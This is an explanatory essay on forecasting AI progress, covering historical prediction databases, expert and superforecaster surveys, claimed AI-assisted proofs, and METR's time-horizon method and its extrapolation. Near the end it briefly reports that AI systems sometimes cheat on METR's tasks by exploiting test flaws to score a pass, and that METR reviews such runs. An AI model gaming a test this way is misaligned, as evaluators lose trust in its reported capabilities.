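Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Another column listed how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

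"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave a date without reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. The non-experts included Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, and the experts included Darrach, the journalist from *Life*. Five people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Given this sorting, the similarity between the groups is not surprising.

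Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecasters' field:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, though the data are very sparse. Researchers working on AGI predicted dates similar to the futurists', while other AI researchers were more cautious. This doesn't show that any group was more accurate. These data therefore don't test the claim that experts do no better than non-experts, and anyone who takes that claim from the 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues is repeating the same error.

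Predictions still cluster in the recount, but less tightly. In the recount, 36% of predictions fell in a window of 10 to 25 years, while the original figures put the same share in the narrower window of 16 to 25 years. Among AI researchers who weren't working on AGI, only about a quarter of predictions fell in the wider window. The finding that forecasters disagree widely also holds, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Predictions were often fifty years apart, so many must be badly wrong no matter when human-level AI arrives.

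### Who publishes a date

Even a correctly labelled database covers only people who published a date, and they may not be typical. There is little reason for people to announce, or journalists to report, a belief that human-level AI is a century away.

Some leading scientists of the 1960s were sceptical. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that a computer of the day would eventually read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Neither sceptic named a year in these remarks, so a database of predicted dates would omit them.

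Most of the forecasts in the database also come from a few groups. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in a cleaned-up version came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people who might never have volunteered a date. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years (rounding brings the total to 101%). Nearly three-quarters therefore expected it to take more than 20 years.

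In a 1972 poll of researchers, 59% of respondents predicted human-level AI within 50 years. That period ended in 2022 without any system that people generally accepted as human-level, so many of the respondents were too optimistic. But the poll shows that the famous predictions didn't represent what most researchers believed at the time.

A modest difference in how likely people are to publish a date could hide this majority. If respondents who expected AI within 20 years were five times as likely to publish one as the others, they would supply 65% of the published dates despite being only 27% of the field. Armstrong and Sotala's coding makes the imbalance worse because it records a survey of any size as a single median prediction.

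Selection may explain only part of the contrast. Simon, Minsky and Good made their boldest predictions before 1970, so some of the caution in the 1972 poll could come from researchers who had changed their minds. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, little is known about how the poll was run. Shannon's and Pierce's remarks suggest that at least some of the caution was there all along.

### "AI has always been twenty years away"

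Only about a third of the predictions in the database put human-level AI roughly twenty years away. Sceptics therefore exaggerate the history when they argue, as they sometimes do, that AI is still twenty years away because it always has been. For long periods, few people gave any date. The database's compilers found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. According to Muehlhauser, the AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that gave advice in one narrow field.

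The argument would have a problem even if everyone had always said human-level AI was twenty years away. Whether it arrives in 2035 or 2100, every forecast of its arrival by 1978, 1980 or 1994 was bound to fail. The failures are equally likely under either date (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they favour neither.

Chess shows that a forecast can be right even after earlier ones like it have failed. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By 1987 his prediction was twenty years overdue, and a sceptic could have said that a computer champion had always been ten years away. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

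The long wait can still be evidence for a later date if we know nothing about how AI is progressing. Suppose AI has the same unknown chance of arriving each year, and that before research began we considered every possible value of that chance equally likely. After 20 years without success, the chance of AI in the next 20 years would be 49%. After 70 years, roughly the time since the field began, it would be 22%. This reasoning uses only the years without AI, not the failed forecasts. It also assumes that research never brings AI closer, so it is a poor guide when we can measure progress directly.

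The failed forecasts show how much to trust the forecasters. A poor record is a reason to ignore a researcher who predicts human-level AI within twenty years, but not to think it less likely than before the prediction.

Tracking a forecaster's predicted date over time can help distinguish a real estimate from a habit. If people always say twenty years out of habit, the date moves back by a year every year. Good's date moved back slightly faster than that, since he expected a wait of about 20 years in 1959 and 24 years in 1970. Eli Lifland's recent forecasts moved the other way. His median was 39 years away in 2021 and nine years away in January 2026, although the first forecast was for transformative AI and the second for AGI. A habit of saying twenty years can't explain that change, but new evidence or a shift in the beliefs of people around him could.

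## How forecasts of AI progress made since 2021 have scored

Most people who have forecast AI progress since 2021 have underestimated it, at least on the questions resolved so far, whereas Simon, Minsky and Good expected human-level AI too early. The resolved questions concern test scores, competitions and company revenue, since almost all the dates forecast for AGI are still in the future.

### The 2022 tournament

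In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that it had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They worked in teams over four months and wrote down the reasons for their forecasts, with prizes for good reasoning. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

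The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Four of these were about how AI would do on tests: MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; QuALITY, which tests the reading of long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

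| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the experts' forecast fitted the result. The rapid improvement of large language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one observation than to four. A combined ratio of about 4 is therefore fairer than the product of the four ratios, about 65, which would be a very strong reason to prefer the experts' view of AI.

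Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both AI and green technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were more accurate as a result. Their better scores may therefore owe as much to optimism about their own subject as to insight.

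Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The questions favored the rule somewhat, because many were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule.

Participants in the tournament also forecast when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median of the nine AI experts who answered was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. At the time, forecasts for comparable systems on the website Metaculus ranged from 2028 to 2040. One argument the teams gave for later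 dates was the poor record of earlier AI forecasters such as Kurzweil.

Some of the longer-range answers contradict each other. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The AI experts' median was 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, because it includes every case in which the event happens by 2070. The 2070 question was worded differently and called the event "transformative AI". Forecasters whose answers about the same event are this inconsistent have probably not thought hard about it, so their medians deserve less weight than their precision suggests.

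The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make new forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, which allows comparisons between the groups.

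This panel gave the 2050 median for AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms top professionals across non-physical work. Its short-range forecasts are easier to check, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares several of them with results. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined the panel that August. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes four times out of five.

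| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
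| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the panel forecast lower scores than Todd on the two benchmarks, so they missed by more than he did. Superforecasters were about half a year late on revenue, a small error for a quantity growing that fast, but the LiveCodeBench Pro score was already more than double Todd's forecast a year before his target date.

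Many of the panel's main forecasts are for 2030. The median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by then, about four times the level when the panel answered, and to use 7% of US electricity. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on a discussion forum, also reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms every human software engineer. A commenter argued that the announcement misreported the answers to that question, so the 23% is best left out of any comparison until someone settles the dispute.

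### How wording moves the researchers' dates

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Researchers answered the last round in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026.

Each round used two descriptions of full human-level ability. Some researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* quotes as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Others estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the results for 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak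 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives those for 2024:

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that every occupation is automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. The survey team doesn't know why the two dates are so far apart. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent. But a writer can quote the survey correctly for either an early date (2042) or a late one (2098).

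Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, proposes reporting a range of years, which is more informative than a single median year. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. The choices made along the way affect the result, which is why Adamczewski prefers a range. For the 2023 answers, the range spans 55 years, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

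The change over time is more trustworthy than any one date because the surveys kept the same wording. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. So researchers changed their minds substantially after 2022 on both questions.

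Another problem is that the people who replied may not represent the field. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% answered. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. These two effects probably push the median in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

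### The unsolved mathematics problem

According to Todd, researchers' median forecast in the December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that it can. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the company had about 10,000 AI agents work on the problem for 88 hours.

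OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though it still needed more scrutiny. At the time, no outside group had verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

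A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean code does not match the written paper, though this probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Institute's verdict is separate, and Todd expects that formal validation could take several years.

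The forecast no longer depends on that one proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the 17-million-line Riemann proof and that every step passed. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that nobody outside the team had yet checked the new Navier–Stokes claim.

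Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) found on 25 November that nobody outside the two teams had reported doing so for either November proof, though James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was already 98 or 99% sure of the Riemann one. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes an outside check on a third problem, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the code addressed the right question and accepted a proof of the problem's first half. The survey median of 2054 was about 28 years too late, and it would look reasonable only if all these claims failed, which is now very unlikely.

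A median of 2054 allows some chance of an earlier solution, and the LEAP panel estimated such chances directly. In 2025 its median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the middle half of their answers for 2040 between 30% and 81%. The panel's wording also counts work like Alpöge's, in which a person chose the approach and the AI supplied key steps. It is less clear whether such work counts as AI solving the problem under the survey's wording.

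Todd himself gave this only a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, but the phrase suggests one close to zero. If he meant 1% or less, he gave what happened at most a tenth of the probability that the LEAP experts did, which was 10%. One question is weak evidence of how well either Marcus or Schmidt forecasts.

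### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

Todd compares how groups of forecasters did over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and in his view only a little. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18.

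The finding that almost everyone was too slow suits him, because he had argued publicly for early dates and critics had accused him of falling for company hype. He is also partly grading his own forecasts. He counts about three of the informal forecasts in his March 2025 article as on track and three or four as too slow. Of his five formal LEAP forecasts, three are within his stated range and two were much too slow. Admitting that his own forecasts were too slow supports his main claim, even though it looks like an admission against his interest.

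His results are still fairly solid where others can check them. The benchmark scores and revenue figures are public, and the Forecasting Research Institute independently found the same order in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. His verdict on company leaders is more generous. Waiting 18 months instead of six triples the wait. If the same factor applied to a leader who promised AGI in three years, AGI would arrive in three to nine years, and a reader planning around the earlier date could be badly wrong.

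Todd's ranking concerns the direction of the errors, not whether people allowed for enough uncertainty. Nicholas Carlini, who researches AI security, asked people questions about AI's future and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. Most gave ranges that were too narrow. A forecaster who corrects the direction by moving a narrow range a few years earlier, without widening it, can be just as overconfident as before.

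### Why the forecasts ran slow

Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors, and they probably apply to many other people. The first is that AI progress sped up around 2024. The second is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the older one, and Todd often put his forecast halfway between the two.

Suppose a quantity doubles every eight months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. After two years it grows 8-fold on the old trend and 64-fold on the new. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is about 23-fold, which is too low by a factor of nearly three if the new trend holds. This hedge was sensible given what people knew, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed. A better forecast would have kept the same central guess but given a range wide enough to include both trends.

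His second reason is that he read percentage scores on the wrong scale. Todd says early progress on a benchmark tends to look more like doubling, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 64% after two and a half years, compared with 12% if it gains two points every six months.

A score can't keep doubling, because it can't pass 100%. One fix is to double the odds of a correct answer instead of the score. Starting from 2%, that gives about 40% after two and a half years, with growth slowing as the score approaches 100%. This is lower than the 64% forecast from doubling the score, but still more than three times the linear forecast.

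Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts since then have been more accurate.

### The forecasts that held

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

Sceptics can fairly count this as a success, but it is weak evidence for their view over that of people who expect AGI early. Todd thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and still predicted the same quiet economy. If both views make a quiet economy in 2026 about equally likely, observing it has a likelihood ratio near 1. It would be strong evidence only against someone who had predicted visible mass unemployment or a growth boom by this year.

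The LEAP forecast that AI will assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030 is a better test of economic effects. If the share is far lower by then while benchmark scores keep rising, forecasters will have underestimated how quickly AI would improve and overestimated how much people would use it.

### Whether dates should now move earlier

If recent forecasts were too slow, it is tempting to take any current date for AGI and move it forward. For a date that someone set in 2022 and never revised, this is reasonable. Suppose that person gave a 20% chance that the tournament's AI experts had a better picture of AI progress than its superforecasters. With a likelihood ratio of 4 for the test results, the chance rises to 50%. (Treating the four results as independent would push it to 94%, which is too much.)

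Unlike earlier forecasters, people making forecasts in 2026 have seen these results. The researchers' median had already moved from 2059 to 2042 by the end of 2024, before most of the surprises in Todd's list. Subtracting five years from a new forecast because older ones underestimated progress may therefore count the same evidence twice.

The adjustment makes sense only if forecasters still react too slowly to what they see, and there is weak evidence that they do. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions. The researchers' median moved earlier in all three revisions between 2016 and 2024. But that would happen one time in eight if each revision were equally likely to go either way. Each round also had different respondents, and the faster progress after 2022 may explain two of the three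 moves.

A larger difficulty is that the surprises came mostly in mathematics, programming and revenue, while AGI on the LEAP definition covers all non-physical professional work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that skill at solving the hardest mathematics problems doesn't carry over to tasks such as planning a wedding. A mathematical proof has a definite statement and a computer can check it, unlike most professional work. The results therefore justify changing forecasts about mathematics more than forecasts about desk jobs in general.

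Forecasters who accurately predict next year's benchmark scores are not necessarily right about later decades. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. It did not test beliefs about AGI dates in the same way, but the result is a reason not to assume that the forecasters who were most accurate on benchmarks also have the best date for AGI.

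How far to move a date therefore depends on the pace of progress the forecaster assumed. If the forecaster assumed AI would return to its pace before 2024, the date should probably be earlier, because progress has now stayed on the faster trend for over two years. If the forecaster already extended the faster trend, the date already reflects the correction, and moving it earlier still would require evidence that progress is speeding up again.

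## Extending an exponential trend: the case of METR's time horizons

Many forecasters estimate the pace of AI progress from a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The chart plots each system's 50% time horizon against its release date. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, that the system completes half the time. It rises from about two seconds in 2019 to more than half a day in 2026. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, and people extend the line to predict when AI will do a month's or a year's work.

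### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

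METR first timed people with an average of about five years of relevant experience, who made over 800 attempts at tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, METR fitted a logistic curve, which gives the probability p of success on a task of length t:

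p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fit chooses h and β for each system. The formula is easier to read as odds:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

When a task's length equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

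The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete. People often misread it as the time the system can work alone, but systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running a system again on a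 task it failed would therefore often not help.

### The series and its slope

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading systems. The first five come from Time Horizon 1.1, an expanded set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) announced in January.

| System | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
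| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for Mythos Preview. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

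METR's last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

ln h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trust this slope more than any single horizon because errors tend to shift all the horizons in the same direction. If METR happened to pick easy tasks, every system's horizon would be too long, which would raise the line without making it much steeper.

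Time Horizon 1.1 gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress may have sped up, but the 89-day estimate is based on only a handful of systems. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old task set, and it fell to 131 largely because METR changed the tasks, since most of the AI systems were the same. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% on the new set and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

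On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software was meant to find the h and β that best fitted the results, but a leftover setting also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve tends to lengthen the 50% horizon of a strong system and shorten that of a weak one. METR's statistician Alexander Barry reported that the fix lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

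The three doubling times and the first five rows of the table predate the fix. The fix doesn't seem to have changed the slope much. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) refitted the line to data METR had published by October and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154.

### A working month and a working year

To extend the trend, a forecaster needs a starting point, a target and a doubling time d:

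days to the target = d × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

From Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, it would take 3.8 doublings to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 7.4 to reach a working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
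| 196 days | Since 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date when the time horizon reaches a working month by 13 months, and the date when it reaches a working year by 26. The March correction matters much less, because lowering a horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which delays the dates by six weeks at 131 days per doubling.

The starting point matters about as much as the slope. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from five hours, the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, gives a time horizon of one working month in November 2027. Starting from the upper end, 66 hours, gives July 2026, which has already passed. Starting from the newest record is also risky. Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend line, and if part of its lead was luck, every date in the table is too early. A forecaster should start from the fitted line instead.

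The dates also depend on the success rate. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes, so a working month is 7.2 doublings away. At the same 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a working month around the end of August 2028, over a year later than the 50% horizon. The later date is more relevant to someone who needs work done reliably, though even 80% is too low for many jobs.

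Progress has already outpaced the original trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. With a doubling time of 207 days, the leading system a year later should have had a horizon of a little over three hours. METR measured 12 hours, and the lower bound of its interval was five. Kwa and colleagues had noted that progress since 2024 might be faster, in which case a one-month horizon could arrive in 2027 or even late 2026. Their main estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. They warned that this range left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, which together accounted for most of their uncertainty.

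### How wide the range should be

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) includes some of that missing uncertainty by modeling the logarithm of a technology's cost or performance as a random walk with drift. In each period, the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K.

In a random walk, an unusually good year permanently raises the level from which later growth starts. A forecaster who fits a line instead treats that year as a blip and expects the next value to fall back to the line.

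If the forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes, the forecast for n periods ahead has an error with variance

K²(n + n²/m)

The first term, K²n, comes from the n future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true drift. An average of m past changes has variance K²/m, and the forecaster applies that average n times, which multiplies the variance by n². Once n is larger than m, most of the error comes from the drift estimate. A forecaster with three years of data who predicts more than three years ahead is therefore relying mainly on a drift that can't be estimated precisely from three years of data.

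For example, suppose the time horizon grows by an average of 0.7 doublings a quarter, which matches a doubling time of about 131 days. Suppose also that K is 0.5 doublings, which is only a guess, and that there are 12 quarters of data. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the forecasts are:

| Date | Central forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 (6 quarters) | 220 hours | 58–840 hours |
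| February 2029 (12 quarters) | 4,100 hours | 460–36,000 hours |

By 2029 the range runs from under three working months to about 18 working years. Even the nearer forecast is much less certain than a single date suggests. The central forecast passes one working month around June 2027, but on these assumptions there is only about a 60% chance that the horizon will be above that length in August.

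Farmer and Lafond tested the idea on 53 technologies, from chemicals to solar panels. For each one, they made forecasts as of many past years, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened. The simplest version of the model underestimated the errors because good years tended to follow good years. Once they allowed for this, the errors grew with the forecast's length roughly as the model predicted, and a single distribution fitted all the technologies.

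That is good evidence for the method, but the ranges for METR's data should probably be wider still. The formula assumes that the forecaster knows today's value, whereas METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 could be too low by a factor of five. It also assumes that the drift stays the same, which has already been false once if progress sped up around 2024.

### Too few long tasks

Intervals have become so wide because the best AI systems now complete most of METR's tasks. A horizon is well measured when a suite has many tasks shorter than it and many longer. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. Only five tasks take a person 16 hours, and none takes more than 30. METR therefore warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its February progress report, a month after launching the suite, METR (2026) described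 it as nearly saturated.

Barry shows that horizon estimates can behave oddly at the edge of the task suite. He altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the original data, Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where the suite has few tasks to constrain it.

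Other reasonable choices also lower the figure for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Do both | 5.3 hours |

The adjustment for errors matters because the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length someone overestimated. Barry found that about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so large mistakes are common. He stresses that the size of the adjustment is very uncertain. The drop from leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these problems.

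AI systems also sometimes cheat, getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR looks for such runs, and several people review them before rescoring. Because there are so few long tasks, a horizon could change a lot depending on whether METR counts a handful of these runs as failures, counts them as successes or drops them.

All four values in the table are within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so they will surprise only readers who remember "12 hours" without the interval.

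### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Many criticisms of METR's chart concern how long the tasks really take. For a forecast, it matters most whether METR's estimates are off by the same factor for short and long tasks. If METR overstates every length by a factor of ten, the whole line is too high but has the right slope, and the forecast dates move later by 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at 131 days per doubling. If METR overstates only the lengths of the long tasks, the slope is wrong, and the error in the date grows with every doubling.

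METR's data contain a large error of the first kind. Its testers are as unfamiliar with each task as a new hire would be. When METR had people fix issues in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A horizon measured against experienced staff would therefore be much shorter, and a system would reach any given horizon about 10 to 18 months later if the doubling time stayed the same.

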